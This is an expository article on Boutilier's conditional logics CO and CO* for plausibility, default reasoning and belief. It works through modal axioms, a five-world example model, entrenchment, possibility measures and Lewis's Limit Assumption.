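# Belief and Default Inference in Conditional Logics of Plausibility

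## Default reasoning, belief and possible worlds

Conditional logics of plausibility are formal systems for reasoning about what an agent believes and what is normally the case. They define both using a single ranking of possible worlds by plausibility. A possible world is a complete way things could be, in which every sentence of the language is either true or false. The agent believes whatever is true at all the most plausible worlds. The rule "if A, normally B" holds when B is true at the most plausible of the worlds where A is true. Craig Boutilier, a computer scientist at Toronto and later at the University of British Columbia, developed the logic CO using this approach in the early 1990s. He drew on philosophers' work on knowledge and "if" sentences, and on attempts in artificial intelligence to make machines reason with rules of thumb.

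### What "if … then" leaves out

A default is a general rule that tolerates exceptions, such as "adults are normally employed." People who accept this default also tend to accept that graduate students are normally adults and that graduate students are normally not employed. It is not odd to hold all three at once. *Modal Logics for Qualitative Possibility and Beliefs* (Boutilier, 2013), a 1992 paper that went online in 2013, uses these three sentences as premises and calls them a standard example from the field.

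Classical logic has trouble with defaults such as "adults are typically employed", "graduate students are typically adults" and "graduate students are typically not employed". Let a stand for "this person is an adult", s for "this person is a graduate student" and e for "this person is employed". Written with the material conditional α → β, which is false only when α is true and β is false, the defaults become a → e, s → a and s → ¬e. The first two imply s → e, which together with s → ¬e implies ¬s, so this person is not a graduate student. Since the same argument applies to anyone, it follows that nobody is a graduate student. Adding the premise s therefore produces a contradiction.

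Writing the exception into the rule, as in (a ∧ ¬s) → e, "adults who are not graduate students are employed", is not enough, because the retired, the ill, the rich, and people between jobs are exceptions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* makes a point about laws of nature that also applies here. A rule that listed every exception would be too cumbersome, and some exceptions are ones nobody has yet met or imagined. Even with a complete list, we could not conclude that a particular adult has a job without first establishing that none of the exceptions applies to her. We usually don't know that, so we make a reasonable guess from the fact that she is an adult.

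Guesses of this kind break a second feature of classical logic, monotonicity, which means that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more premises are added. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (1990), illustrate the contrast with a bird called Tweety. Someone who thinks that most birds fly, and that penguins are birds that do not, hears that Tweety is a bird and infers that Tweety flies. When she hears that Tweety is a penguin, she withdraws the conclusion, although she still accepts all her earlier premises. Inference in which a new premise can remove an earlier conclusion is called nonmonotonic. No translation into material conditionals can reproduce it, because classical consequence is monotonic.

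There is also an older objection to the material conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* traces much modern work on "if" to a 1929 paper by Frank Ramsey, in which a man leaves a cake uneaten because he thinks it would upset his stomach. Read as a material conditional, "if he eats the cake he will be ill" is true simply because he does not eat it. People who think he is wrong about the cake cannot deny the sentence, even though they clearly disagree with him. Similarly, a → e and a → ¬e are both true of any child, because a child is not an adult, so their truth in that case gives no information about adults.

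Expressing the default therefore requires a conditional whose truth depends only on suitable cases in which its antecedent is true. These cases are possible worlds. We write α ⇒ β for "if α, normally β".

### Possible worlds and accessibility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) introduces the method with the example of Zoe, who wonders what is in her yard. There may or may not be a hen, and there may or may not be a dog, which makes four possible worlds. The hen clucks constantly, the dog never barks, and Zoe can hear the yard but not see it. Suppose there is a hen and no dog. Zoe hears clucking, which rules out the two worlds without a hen, but she cannot tell the other two apart. She knows there is a hen because both remaining worlds contain one, but she does not know whether there is a dog because only one of them contains a dog.

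A Kripke model, the standard structure for modal logic since the 1960s, has the same ingredients: a set of worlds, a list of the basic sentences true at each, and an accessibility relation R between worlds. When wRv holds, v is accessible from w, or, as logicians like to put it, w "sees" v. Two operators report what goes on at the accessible worlds:

- □α ("box") is true at w if α is true at every world that w sees.
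- ◇α ("diamond") is true at w if α is true at at least one world that w sees.

□ and ◇ can each be defined from the other, since ◇α is equivalent to ¬□¬α. Formulas containing □ are true or false at worlds, just as plain sentences are, so boxes can be nested. □□α is true at a world when α is true at every world reachable from it in two steps along the accessibility relation.

The mathematics does not fix what accessibility means. In Zoe's case, one world is accessible from another if she cannot tell them apart, so the relation holds in both directions and relates every world to itself. In a logic of belief, the worlds accessible from a given world are those compatible with what the agent believes there. The actual world need not be among them, because people can have false beliefs. In the plausibility logics, wRv means that v is at least as plausible as w, so each world is related to itself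 but never to a less plausible one.

### The modal axioms

General principles about □ correspond to conditions on R. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tabulates the ones that matter most for knowledge and belief.

| Axiom | Formula | In words | Condition on accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | □(α → β) → (□α → □β) | If an implication and its antecedent hold at all accessible worlds, so does its consequent | none |
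| T | □α → α | What holds at all accessible worlds holds here | every world sees itself |
| D | □α → ◇α | What holds at all accessible worlds holds at one at least | every world sees some world |
| 4 | □α → □□α | If α holds at all accessible worlds, then □α does as well | if w sees v and v sees u, then w sees u |
| 5 | ¬□α → □¬□α | If α fails at some accessible world, then □α fails at all of them | worlds seen from one world see each other |
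| .2 | ◇□α → □◇α | If □α holds at some accessible world, then ◇α holds at all of them | any two worlds seen from one world both see some common world |

If □ is read as knowledge, axiom T means that whatever one knows is true. Beliefs can be false, so logics of belief drop T and keep D, which only rules out believing both α and ¬α. Axioms 4 and 5, which philosophers dispute, are principles of introspection. Axiom 4 means that whoever knows something knows that she knows it, and axiom 5 means that whoever does not know something knows that she does not know it.

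The axiom .3 also matters for rankings. It requires that, of any two worlds accessible from the same world, at least one is accessible from the other, so accessibility never splits into incomparable branches. Where T also holds, one can write .3 as (◇α ∧ ◇β) → (◇(α ∧ ◇β) ∨ ◇(β ∧ ◇α)).

Each named system adds some of these axioms to classical propositional logic. All of them include K and two rules: from α and α → β infer β, and from a theorem α infer □α. S4 has the axioms K, T and 4. Adding .2 to S4 gives S4.2, and adding .3 to S4 gives S4.3, in which .2 is a theorem. S5 has K, T and 5, from which 4 follows. It is the logic of Zoe's situation, where accessibility divides the worlds into groups and she cannot tell apart the worlds within a group. KD45 has K, D, 4 and 5. It is also called "weak S5" because it requires only that what one accepts be consistent, whereas S5 requires that it be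 true.

### A model with five worlds

The reader can check these definitions by hand in a small model with three sentences, a, s and e, about one person. The model contains five of the eight possible combinations of true and false and ranks them in three levels.

| Level | Worlds | The person is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (most plausible) | (a, ¬s, e) | an adult with a job, not a graduate student |
| | (¬a, ¬s, ¬e) | a child |
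| 1 | (a, s, ¬e) | a graduate student without a job |
| | (a, ¬s, ¬e) | an adult with neither a job nor a place at graduate school |
| 2 (least plausible) | (a, s, e) | a graduate student with a job |

The model contains only these five worlds. In each of the three missing combinations, someone who is not an adult attends graduate school or has a job, so the model rules out such people entirely. The level 0 worlds have access to themselves and each other, the level 1 worlds have access to four worlds, and (a, s, e) has access to all five.

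At (a, ¬s, ¬e), the jobless adult at level 1, ◇e is true because that world sees (a, ¬s, e). □(s → ¬e) is also true there, because the only employed student is at level 2, which a level 1 world does not see. At (a, s, e), □(s → ¬e) is false, since that world sees itself. This is a counterexample to axiom 5, which would require ¬□(s → ¬e), true at (a, s, e), to be true at every world that (a, s, e) sees. It is false at all four worlds of levels 0 and 1. T, 4 and .3 hold throughout, as they do in any ranking where every two worlds are comparable. The box of a plausibility ranking therefore satisfies S4.3 but not S5.

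The most plausible world at which a is true is (a, ¬s, e), and e is true there, so a ⇒ e holds. There are no graduate students at level 0. The most plausible world with one is (a, s, ¬e), where the student is an adult without a job, so s ⇒ a and s ⇒ ¬e both hold. All three premises are therefore true together in a model with graduate students, and the model can also include one who has a job.

The model also shows how nonmonotonicity arises. If we know only that the person is an adult, we look at the best world where a is true and conclude e. If we also know that the person is a graduate student, we look at the best world where a and s are both true, which is (a, s, ¬e), and conclude ¬e. The extra premise changes which world we look at, but the ranking and the defaults stay the same.

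Kraus and colleagues argue that putting "normally" in front of a material conditional does not achieve the same effect as ⇒, and the five-world example supports them. If "normally" means "at all level 0 worlds", then "normally, if s then e" and "normally, if s then ¬e" are both true, because s is false at both level 0 worlds. Ramsey's cake example has the same problem. Whenever the antecedent describes an exceptional case, a "normally" placed outside the material conditional gives no information about that case. By contrast, s ⇒ ¬e is true and s ⇒ e is false.

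They also distinguish three sorts of information that a reasoning system must handle. Hard constraints, such as that all employees are adults, determine which worlds exist in the model. Soft constraints, which are the defaults, restrict the ranking. Facts about the case at hand go into the antecedent.

### Where the ideas came from

Georg Henrik von Wright began the formal study of knowledge as a modality in 1951. Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) introduced the possible-worlds interpretation, in which an attitude such as belief divides the worlds into those that accord with it and those that do not.

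A few years later, philosophers also used possible worlds to analyse conditionals. Ramsey had suggested that two people arguing over "if p, then q" add p hypothetically to what they know and argue about q on that basis. In 1968, Robert Stalnaker turned this into a truth condition. On his account, "if a, then b" is true if b is true at the world where a holds that otherwise differs least from the actual world. David Lewis's *Counterfactuals* followed in 1973. Ernest Adams and Peter Gärdenfors stayed closer to Ramsey and asked when a conditional is acceptable. Adams answered in terms of conditional probability, and Gärdenfors in terms of changes of belief.

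Researchers in artificial intelligence took up defaults because a program that plans actions has to presume that most things stay as they are and that nothing unforeseen interferes. Around 1980 John McCarthy, Raymond Reiter, and Drew McDermott with Jon Doyle each proposed a formal system that allowed such presumptions. In Reiter's system, "birds fly" becomes a rule of inference that lets us infer that something flies if it is a bird and it is consistent to suppose that it flies.

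Delgrande, in *An Approach to Default Reasoning Based on a First-Order Conditional Logic* (1987), objected that systems such as Reiter's let one reason with defaults but provide little means of reasoning about them. From the premises that penguins are birds, that birds normally fly and that penguins normally do not, one cannot conclude in Reiter's system that birds other than penguins normally fly. One can also assert without contradiction that penguins are birds and that penguins typically aren't birds. Delgrande also thought that whether birds normally fly should depend on facts about birds and flight, not on what is consistent with a reasoner's beliefs.

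Delgrande's alternative, the logic N, treats the default as a sentence with a truth value. The default is true when the consequent holds in the least exceptional worlds where the antecedent holds. The relation "at least as unexceptional as" satisfies the conditions for S4.3. Modus ponens, the step from α and "if α then β" to β, is not valid for defaults in N. At the world (a, s, ¬e) above, a is true and a ⇒ e is true, but e is false. Delgrande recognized that this was necessary, since a logic that allowed the step would turn every exception into a contradiction. To get from "Opus is a bird" to "Opus flies", he added a separate assumption that the world in question is as unexceptional as the known facts permit.

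Kraus and colleagues took a proof-theoretic approach, asking which general rules a nonmonotonic inference relation should satisfy. They also ranked worlds by normality, an idea they took from Yoav Shoham, but regarded the ranking as a technical tool for studying the rules. They distinguished their conditional, "if α, normally β", from the counterfactuals of Stalnaker and Lewis, which concern situations close to the actual one. Their conditional means that α is a good enough reason to believe β, and makes no reference to how things actually are.

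Boutilier's work brought the two lines together. Boutilier (1990), in *Conditional Logics of Normality as Modal Systems*, showed that a family of conditional logics for defaults is equivalent to extensions of S4, so the ordinary box is the only modal operator needed to define the default conditional. This is consistent with the argument that "normally" cannot be a one-place operator, because that argument concerned a single "normally" attached to a material conditional, while the modal definition builds the conditional from several parts. Boutilier (1991), in *Inaccessible Worlds and Irrelevance*, then added an operator for the worlds inaccessible from a given world, which produced the logic CO. His doctoral thesis, *Conditional Logics for Default Reasoning and Belief Revision* (1992), applied the same framework to changes of belief and found the two kinds of reasoning remarkably similar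 in form. Two long papers followed in a single 1994 volume of *Artificial Intelligence*: *Conditional logics of normality*, on defaults, and *Unifying default reasoning and belief revision in a modal framework*, on revision.

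## A logic for ordering worlds by plausibility

A CO-model generalizes the five-world model. It consists of a set W of worlds, a relation R between worlds, and a valuation φ, which assigns to each basic sentence the set of worlds where that sentence is true. Boutilier includes in W both the worlds that fit the agent's current beliefs and those that the agent could come to accept after a change of mind, which might mean all the physically possible worlds or all the logically possible ones.

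As before, wRv means that v is at least as plausible as w. R must satisfy two conditions:

- Transitivity: if wRv and vRu, then wRu.
- Connectedness: for any worlds w and v, wRv or vRw (or both).

Connectedness also covers the case where w and v are the same world, so every world sees itself.

### Why the worlds form a stack

Two worlds are equally plausible if R relates each to the other. Since R is transitive, two worlds that are each as plausible as a third are as plausible as each other. Equally plausible worlds therefore form separate groups, which Boutilier calls clusters.

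Any two clusters are ranked. Let w be a world in one cluster and v a world in another. By connectedness, at least one of them sees the other. Suppose w sees v. Then v does not see w, or they would share a cluster. Every world in w's cluster sees w, and v sees every world in its own cluster, so by transitivity every world in the first cluster sees every world in the second. No world in the second cluster sees any world in the first, because otherwise v would see w by transitivity.

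The result is a single stack of clusters, which in the five-world model are levels 0, 1 and 2. Boutilier draws such stacks with the most plausible worlds at the bottom, so the worlds accessible from a given world are those in its own cluster and below.

The definition allows a stack to have a single cluster, in which case the agent regards all worlds as equally plausible. It also allows infinitely many clusters, with no lowest or no highest one. Nothing in the definition of φ prevents two worlds at different levels from agreeing on every basic sentence.

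### An operator for the worlds out of sight

CO keeps the operator □ and adds a second one, □⁻, which uses the same relation R. The formula □⁻α is true at w if α is true at every world that is not accessible from w under R.

By connectedness, if a world v is not accessible from w, then w is accessible from v. So □⁻α is true at w when α is true at every world strictly less plausible than w. The only world less plausible than the jobless adult (a, ¬s, ¬e) on level 1 is the employed graduate student (a, s, e), so □⁻(s ∧ e) is true at (a, ¬s, ¬e). Every world is accessible from (a, s, e), so □⁻α is true there for every α, even a contradiction.

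Together the two operators cover every world, which lets us define a pair of operators that ignore plausibility:

- [all]α is □α ∧ □⁻α: α is true at every world in the model.
- [some]α is ¬[all]¬α: α is true at at least one world in the model.

A sentence that begins with [all] or [some] has the same truth value at every world of a model, which makes these operators useful for stating defaults. Boutilier's 1990 conditional used □ alone, so it was trivially true at any world from which no world satisfying the antecedent was accessible. The level 0 worlds of the five-world model have no access to worlds with graduate students, so "graduate students normally have jobs" and "graduate students normally have no jobs" would both be true there. Boutilier came to think it unreasonable for only the more normal worlds to determine which defaults are true, and in 1991 he redefined the conditional using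 [all] and [some].

□⁻ also lets us state exactly where in the stack a sentence stops being true. If □α and □⁻¬α are both true at w, then α is true at every world in w's cluster and below, and false at every world above. In the five-world model, both formulas are true at (a, ¬s, ¬e) when α is s → ¬e, and the change from true to false falls between levels 1 and 2.

No formula built with □ alone can do this. The truth value of such a formula at w depends only on worlds that can be reached from w through successive steps of accessibility. By transitivity, all of these are accessible from w itself, so the worlds above w do not affect the formula's truth value. Suppose we add a second world to level 2, a copy of the level 1 world with the unemployed graduate student. The new world is inaccessible from (a, ¬s, ¬e) and e is false in it, so □⁻(s ∧ e) changes from true to false at (a, ¬s, ¬e). But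 every formula whose only modal operator is □ keeps its truth value there.

Boutilier built on two earlier works. Lloyd Humberstone's *Inaccessible Worlds* (1983) studied a modal logic with one operator for accessible worlds and one for inaccessible worlds. In *All I Know* (1990), Hector Levesque used an operator N to express that a given sentence is all an agent believes. As Halpern and Lakemeyer describe it in *Multi-Agent Only Knowing* (2018), Nα is true if α is true at every world that the agent does not consider possible. □⁻ is the counterpart of N.

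Levesque's system divides worlds into only two groups, those the agent considers possible and those it does not, and the division is the same whichever world we evaluate a formula at. In CO the dividing line depends on the world of evaluation, so a model can contain many lines, one above each cluster. *Epistemic Entrenchment in Autoepistemic Logic* (Boutilier 1992) presents this as the main advantage over Levesque's system and over epistemic logics generally, in which an agent cannot hold one belief more firmly than another.

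### The axioms

CO adds six axioms to classical propositional logic. K, T and 4 are familiar from S4, and the other three concern □⁻.

| Axiom | Formula | What makes it true in every CO-model |
|---|---|---|
| K | □(α → β) → (□α → □β) | nothing about the order |
| K′ | □⁻(α → β) → (□⁻α → □⁻β) | nothing about the order |
| T | □α → α | every world sees itself |
| 4 | □α → □□α | R is transitive |
| S | α → □⁻◇α | if w does not see v, then v sees w |
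| H | [some](□α ∧ □⁻β) → [all](α ∨ β) | for any world w, each world is one that w sees or one that w does not see |

The two rules of inference are modus ponens and the step from a theorem α to [all]α.

To prove S, suppose that α is true at w, and let v be any world that w does not see. Then v sees w by connectedness, so ◇α is true at v. This holds for every world that w does not see, so □⁻◇α is true at w.

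To prove H, suppose that □α and □⁻β are both true at some world w, and let v be any world. If w sees v, then α is true at v. If w does not see v, then β is true at v. Either way α ∨ β is true at v, so [all](α ∨ β) is true. This proof uses neither transitivity nor connectedness.

Axiom S guarantees a single stack. Suppose a model consists of two stacks, and no world in either stack sees a world in the other. Formulas whose only modal operator is □ cannot distinguish this model from an ordinary CO-model, because evaluating them never takes us outside the stack where we start. As Boutilier noted in 1991, the logic of □ stays the same if we replace connectedness with the weaker condition that any two worlds seen from a common world are comparable. Formulas that also contain □⁻ can distinguish the two models. Let α be true only at w, in the first stack, and let v be in the second. Neither world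 sees the other, so ◇α is false at v and S fails at w.

### Completeness, and a gap in the printed axioms

Boutilier states that a formula is provable in CO exactly when it is true at every world of every CO-model. This combines soundness, which follows from proofs like the two above, and completeness, which Boutilier proved in 1991 using a technique of Humberstone's. The 1991 list of axioms includes a seventh, 4′: □⁻α → □⁻□⁻α. It holds because strict inferiority is transitive, so if v is less plausible than w and u is less plausible than v, then u is less plausible than w. In the 1992 papers, including *What is a Default Priority?*, Boutilier omits 4′ and claims completeness for the remaining six axioms.

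Neither list is strong enough to prove ◇□⁻α → □⁻α, which is true throughout every CO-model. If w sees v, then v is at least as plausible as w, so any world less plausible than w is also less plausible than v. Therefore, if α holds at all worlds less plausible than v, it holds at all worlds less plausible than w.

An artificial example with two worlds, w and v, shows that this formula is not provable from the seven axioms. Let each world be accessible from itself and from the other. Reinterpret □⁻ so that it covers only v at w and no worlds at v. All seven axioms remain true, whatever sentences we put for α and β, and the two rules never lead from such formulas to a false one. Everything provable from the axioms is therefore true in the example. Let ⊥ be a contradiction. □⁻⊥ is true at v, where □⁻ covers no worlds, so ◇□⁻⊥ is true at w. But □⁻⊥ is false at w, where □⁻ covers v, so ◇□⁻⊥ → □⁻⊥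 is false at w and is not provable.

A small change to the example shows that 4′ does not follow from the other six axioms either. Let □⁻ at v cover w, and let α be true at v only. The six axioms still hold, but □⁻α is true at w and □⁻□⁻α is false there.

Both examples work because the axioms allow □ and □⁻ to cover some of the same worlds. Halpern and Lakemeyer found that Levesque's logic allows the same overlap, but his axioms are sound and complete with or without it, provided that the two sets together include every world. In CO the overlap matters because the worlds must also form an order. Adding ◇□⁻α → □⁻α as an axiom makes the list complete. 4′ then becomes a theorem, because S gives □⁻α → □⁻◇□⁻α and the new axiom reduces □⁻◇□⁻α to □⁻□⁻α. Arguments that work directly with the models do not depend on the choice of axioms.

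### CO*, in which nothing consistent is impossible

A CO-model can omit worlds, as the five-world model does. Boutilier's second logic, CO*, requires that every assignment of true and false to the basic sentences occur at at least one world. We can turn the five-world model into a CO*-model by adding the three missing worlds at a new level 3.

The corresponding axiom, LP, is [some]α for every satisfiable propositional α. "Propositional" means that α contains no modal operators, and "satisfiable" means that at least one assignment of truth values makes it true. Levesque's logic has an equivalent axiom, which in Boutilier's notation is □⁻α → ¬□α for every propositional α that could be false. Such an α must be false at some world, so it cannot hold both at all the worlds in sight and at all the worlds out of sight.

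LP is an odd axiom because one cannot substitute freely into it. If p is a basic sentence, [some]p is an axiom, but [some](p ∧ ¬p) is false in every model. Before using LP, one has to check that α is satisfiable, which a truth table can do for propositional sentences. Halpern and Lakemeyer point out that this check becomes a problem in first-order logic, which has quantifiers such as "every" and "some", because satisfiability is no longer decidable. Levesque's axioms for the first-order version of his logic later turned out to be incomplete.

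CO* is the better choice when an agent should be able to accept any consistent new information. Boutilier uses it for this reason to model belief change in *A Logic for Revision and Subjunctive Queries*. An agent who learns α moves to the most plausible α-worlds, so the model must contain some. CO* also simplifies reasoning about irrelevant information. Concluding that green birds fly requires the model to contain a world where a green bird flies, and LP guarantees one without a separate premise.

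CO suits cases in which some sentences should be beyond revision. In CO we can state that all graduate students are adults by writing [all](s → a), and the five-world model satisfies this. In CO* the same formula is a contradiction, because s ∧ ¬a is satisfiable and LP therefore requires a world where it is true. CO* can at most rank worlds with graduate students who are not adults as very implausible. An agent with such a ranking would be very reluctant to believe that a child was at graduate school, but would believe it if told so. That seems right for a rule of university admissions, but wrong for "all squares have four sides" if "square" and "four-sided" are separate basic sentences about some object. The logic treats their combinations as independent, so LP requires a world with a square that lacks four sides.

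### Comparing sentences

R ranks worlds, but people more often compare sentences, as when they say that rain is more likely than snow. Boutilier defines the comparison as follows:

- α is at least as plausible as β if [all](β → ◇α) is true.

In other words, every world where β is true sees a world where α is true. Suppose α and β each have a most plausible, or best, world. If the definition is satisfied, the best β-world sees some α-world, so the best α-world is at least as plausible as the best β-world. Conversely, if the best β-world sees the best α-world, so does every other β-world, because each sees the best β-world and R is transitive. So the definition amounts to comparing the best world of each sentence.

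The definition does not mention best worlds, and it also works when there are none. Suppose there is an endless series of worlds, each more plausible than the one before, with α true at every even-numbered world and β at every odd-numbered one. Neither sentence has a best world. But for every β-world there is a more plausible α-world, and for every α-world a more plausible β-world, so the two sentences are equally plausible.

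Any two sentences are comparable. If α is not at least as plausible as β, then some β-world v sees no α-world. By connectedness, every α-world sees v, so β is at least as plausible as α. A sentence true nowhere in the model ranks below every sentence true somewhere in it.

Plausibility does not measure how firmly the agent holds a belief. All the agent's beliefs are true at the most plausible worlds, so they are all equally plausible. To tell them apart we need to ask how readily the agent would give each one up. Giving up α means accepting that ¬α might be true, so the firmness of a belief depends on the plausibility of its negation. This is entrenchment:

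- α is at least as entrenched as β if ¬β is at least as plausible as ¬α, that is, if [all](¬α → ◇¬β) is true.

In the five-world model, ¬s ("this person is not a graduate student") and s → ¬e ("if this person is a graduate student, this person has no job") are both true at level 0. Level 0 is accessible from every world, so [all](¬s → ◇(s → ¬e)) and [all]((s → ¬e) → ◇¬s) are true, and the two sentences are equally plausible.

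The formula s → ¬e is strictly more entrenched than ¬s. Its negation, s ∧ e, is true only at (a, s, e). That world is accessible from itself, and s is true there, so [all]((s ∧ e) → ◇s) is true and s → ¬e is at least as entrenched as ¬s. The converse would require [all](s → ◇(s ∧ e)), which fails at (a, s, ¬e) on level 1 because no world where s ∧ e is true is accessible from there. If the agent learns that the person is a graduate student, it must give up ¬s but keeps s → ¬e, and so concludes that the person has no job.

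The same method works for other sentences. In a finite stack, we can read plausibility from the lowest level at which a sentence is true and entrenchment from the lowest level at which it is false.

| Sentence | Lowest level where true | Lowest level where false |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 |
| s | 1 | 0 |
| ¬s | 0 | 1 |
| a → e | 0 | 1 |
| s → ¬e | 0 | 2 |
| s → a | 0 | none |

A lower number in the middle column means a more plausible sentence, and a higher number in the last column means a more entrenched one. The agent believes the four sentences that are true in every world at level 0. The agent does not believe a or s, so these tie for the lowest entrenchment, although a is more plausible. The sentence s → a is true in every world, so no new information could make the agent give it up. With the three extra worlds of the CO*-model, the last entry in its row becomes 3. It is then the most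 entrenched belief in the table, but the agent could give it up, because in CO* only tautologies are immune to revision.

The rows for a → e and s → ¬e help resolve the conflict between the default about adults and the one about graduate students. Many systems of default reasoning let the user state which rule has priority but don't explain why it should. In *What is a Default Priority?*, Boutilier identifies the priority of a default with the entrenchment of the matching material conditional. Here a → e is first false at level 1 and s → ¬e at level 2, so s → ¬e is more entrenched and the rule about graduate students has priority.

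## Belief, disbelief, possibility and necessity

Plausibility and entrenchment compare one sentence with another. CO can also express what an agent thinks of a single sentence, and Boutilier defines four such attitudes:

- Belief, written Bα, is [some]□α: there is a world such that α is true at every world at least as plausible as it.
- Disbelief is ¬Bα: there is no such world.
- Possibility is [some]α: α is true at some world in the model.
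- Complete necessity is [all]α: α is true at every world in the model.

In the five-world model, the agent believes ¬s because only level 0 worlds are accessible from level 0, and s is false in all of them. It believes neither a nor ¬a, because the child and the employed adult are both at level 0 and accessible from every world. The agent disbelieves s ∧ e, but the sentence is still possible because it is true at (a, s, e). The sentence s → a is true in every world, so it is completely necessary.

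Since Bα begins with [some], it has the same truth value at every world of a model. So the agent believes ¬s even if the actual world is (a, s, ¬e), where this belief is false.

Belief also amounts to a comparison, since Bα is true exactly when α is strictly more plausible than ¬α. For ¬α to be at least as plausible as α, every α-world must see a ¬α-world. This condition fails exactly when some α-world sees only α-worlds, that is, when □α is true somewhere.

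### Not believing, and believing not

Boutilier uses "disbelief" in a weaker sense than everyday English, where disbelieving a story means thinking it is false. In his sense, someone with no opinion about the story disbelieves both it and its negation. The agent in the five-world model disbelieves both a and ¬a without inconsistency, although believing both would be inconsistent.

*The Probability of a Possibility* (Boutilier 1993) uses separate terms for the cases that disbelief covers. An agent accepts α if it believes α and rejects α if it believes ¬α. If it does neither, α is indeterminate. An agent that disbelieves α may therefore either reject it or have no view about it. Here the agent rejects s ∧ e, while a is indeterminate.

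When people say that something is possible, they often mean that it may be true for all they know or believe. This is epistemic possibility, written ¬B¬α, which means that the agent does not believe that α is false. If there are most plausible worlds, α is epistemically possible when it is true at one or more of them. Boutilier's possibility requires only that α be true at some world, however implausible. The sentence s ∧ e is possible in this sense but not epistemically possible. If the agent learned that the person was an employed graduate student, it could revise its beliefs to fit the world (a, s, e), but no world fits a report of a graduate student who is not an adult.

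### Degrees of possibility and necessity

Possibility theory, which Didier Dubois and Henri Prade did most to develop, represents these attitudes with numbers. A possibility distribution π gives each world a degree between 0 and 1. The degree of possibility of a sentence, Π(α), is the highest degree of any world where α is true. This maximum exists if there are finitely many levels. Boutilier interprets the degrees as measures of surprise. If Π(α) = 1, the agent would not be surprised to find that α might be true, and if Π(α) = 0, the agent would never accept α.

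A possibility measure has three defining properties, in which ⊤ is a tautology and ⊥ a contradiction:

- Π(⊤) = 1
- Π(⊥) = 0
- Π(α ∨ β) = max(Π(α), Π(β))

The degree of necessity, N(α), measures how surprised the agent would be to have to give up α. Like entrenchment, it depends on the plausibility of the negation: N(α) = 1 − Π(¬α).

Suppose the worlds at level 0 of the five-world model have degree 1, those at level 1 have degree 0.6, and the one at level 2 has degree 0.3. The three combinations missing from the model have degree 0. Any other numbers in the same order would represent the same ranking.

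| Sentence | Π | N | The agent's attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| s → a | 1 | 1 | completely necessary |
| s → ¬e | 1 | 0.7 | believed |
| ¬s | 1 | 0.4 | believed |
| a | 1 | 0 | indeterminate |
| ¬a | 1 | 0 | indeterminate |
| s | 0.6 | 0 | rejected, but possible |
| s ∧ e | 0.3 | 0 | rejected, but possible |
| s ∧ ¬a | 0 | 0 | impossible |

In every row either Π is 1 or N is 0, because α ∨ ¬α is a tautology and the larger of Π(α) and Π(¬α) must therefore be 1. If Π(α) is below 1, then Π(¬α) is 1 and N(α) is 0. The probabilities of a and ¬a must add up to 1, whereas here both sentences have possibility 1. Beliefs all have a Π of 1, so they can differ only in N. Sentences that the agent rejects all have an N of 0, so they can differ only in Π.

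Each attitude corresponds to a condition on one of the two measures:

| Attitude | In CO | In degrees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete necessity | [all]α | N(α) = 1 | s → a |
| Belief | Bα | N(α) > 0 | ¬s |
| Epistemic possibility | ¬B¬α | Π(α) = 1 | a |
| Possibility | [some]α | Π(α) > 0 | s ∧ e |
| Disbelief | ¬Bα | N(α) = 0 | a, s ∧ e |

Boutilier's paper gives the condition for possibility as Π(¬α) > 0. This is a misprint, since he explains it as meaning that α is true at some world with a degree above zero.

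Complete necessity implies belief, belief implies epistemic possibility, and epistemic possibility implies possibility. The examples show that none of these implications can be reversed. The agent believes ¬s but does not regard it as necessary, it has no belief about a although a is consistent with its beliefs, and it rejects s ∧ e even though s ∧ e is possible.

Indeterminate sentences all have Π = 1 and N = 0. An agent may think the person is far more likely to be an adult than a child, but if it fully believes neither, these degrees do not distinguish the two. Boutilier points out that such an agent has no basis for choosing whether to act on a sentence or on its negation. Possibility theory cannot provide one, so he adds probabilities.

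### Why belief is truth "from some world on"

*Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures* (2013) calls it commonplace to define belief as truth at all the most plausible worlds. If a CO-model has most plausible worlds, this agrees with defining Bα as [some]□α. Suppose α is true at all the most plausible worlds. Each of them sees only most plausible worlds, so □α is true there, and so is Bα. Conversely, suppose □α is true at some world w. Like every world, w sees all the most plausible worlds, so α is true at each of them.

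The definitions give different results when the worlds form an endless series, each more plausible to the agent than the last. There are then no most plausible worlds, so every sentence is vacuously true at all of them. On the commonplace definition, the agent would therefore believe every sentence, including contradictions. On Boutilier's, it believes α only if α becomes true at some point in the series and stays true from there on. If α is true at every second world, the agent believes neither α nor ¬α.

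David Lewis had used the same device for necessity in *Counterfactuals*. *The Limit Assumption* (Kaufmann 2017) compares his definition with a more complicated one by the linguist Angelika Kratzer. Kratzer allows incomparable worlds, so an order may divide into branches, with α true from some point on along one branch and ¬α true from some point on along another. [some]□α and [some]□¬α would then both be true. Kratzer therefore requires that from every world one can reach a world from which only α-worlds are accessible, which is [all]◇□α in CO's notation.

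In a connected order the extra requirement makes no difference. Suppose □α is true at w, and take any other world u. If u sees w, then ◇□α is true at u. If not, then w sees u, and by transitivity w sees everything that u sees. Then □α is true at u, and so is ◇□α.

Kaufmann also shows that in a branching order the simple definition can fail even when best worlds exist. He orders the natural numbers so that no even number has anything better than itself, while the odd numbers form a separate, endless series of improvements. "Even" is true at all the best worlds, but improvements that start from an odd number never lead to an even one. This cannot happen in CO, because the most plausible worlds, if there are any, are accessible from every world.

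### The Limit Assumption

In terms of plausibility, what Lewis called the "Limit Assumption" is that such endless series never prevent a sentence that is true somewhere in the model from having most plausible worlds at which it is true. Every finite model satisfies this assumption. So does every infinite model that is well-founded, which *Revisable Justified Belief* (2015) defines as every non-empty set of worlds having most plausible members.

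Belief alone needs less than this, because it is enough that the model as a whole has most plausible worlds. A conditional needs there to be most plausible worlds among the worlds where its antecedent is true, and there may be none even when the model as a whole has most plausible worlds.

Lewis's objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* reports it, uses a printed line one inch long. Suppose the line were longer than an inch. For any world where it is 1 + x inches long, there is another where the excess is smaller than x. That world is more like ours because the line is closer to its actual length, so no world where the line is longer than an inch is the closest to ours. Lewis granted that the example was not decisive, but preferred a theory that did not assume there is a closest world.

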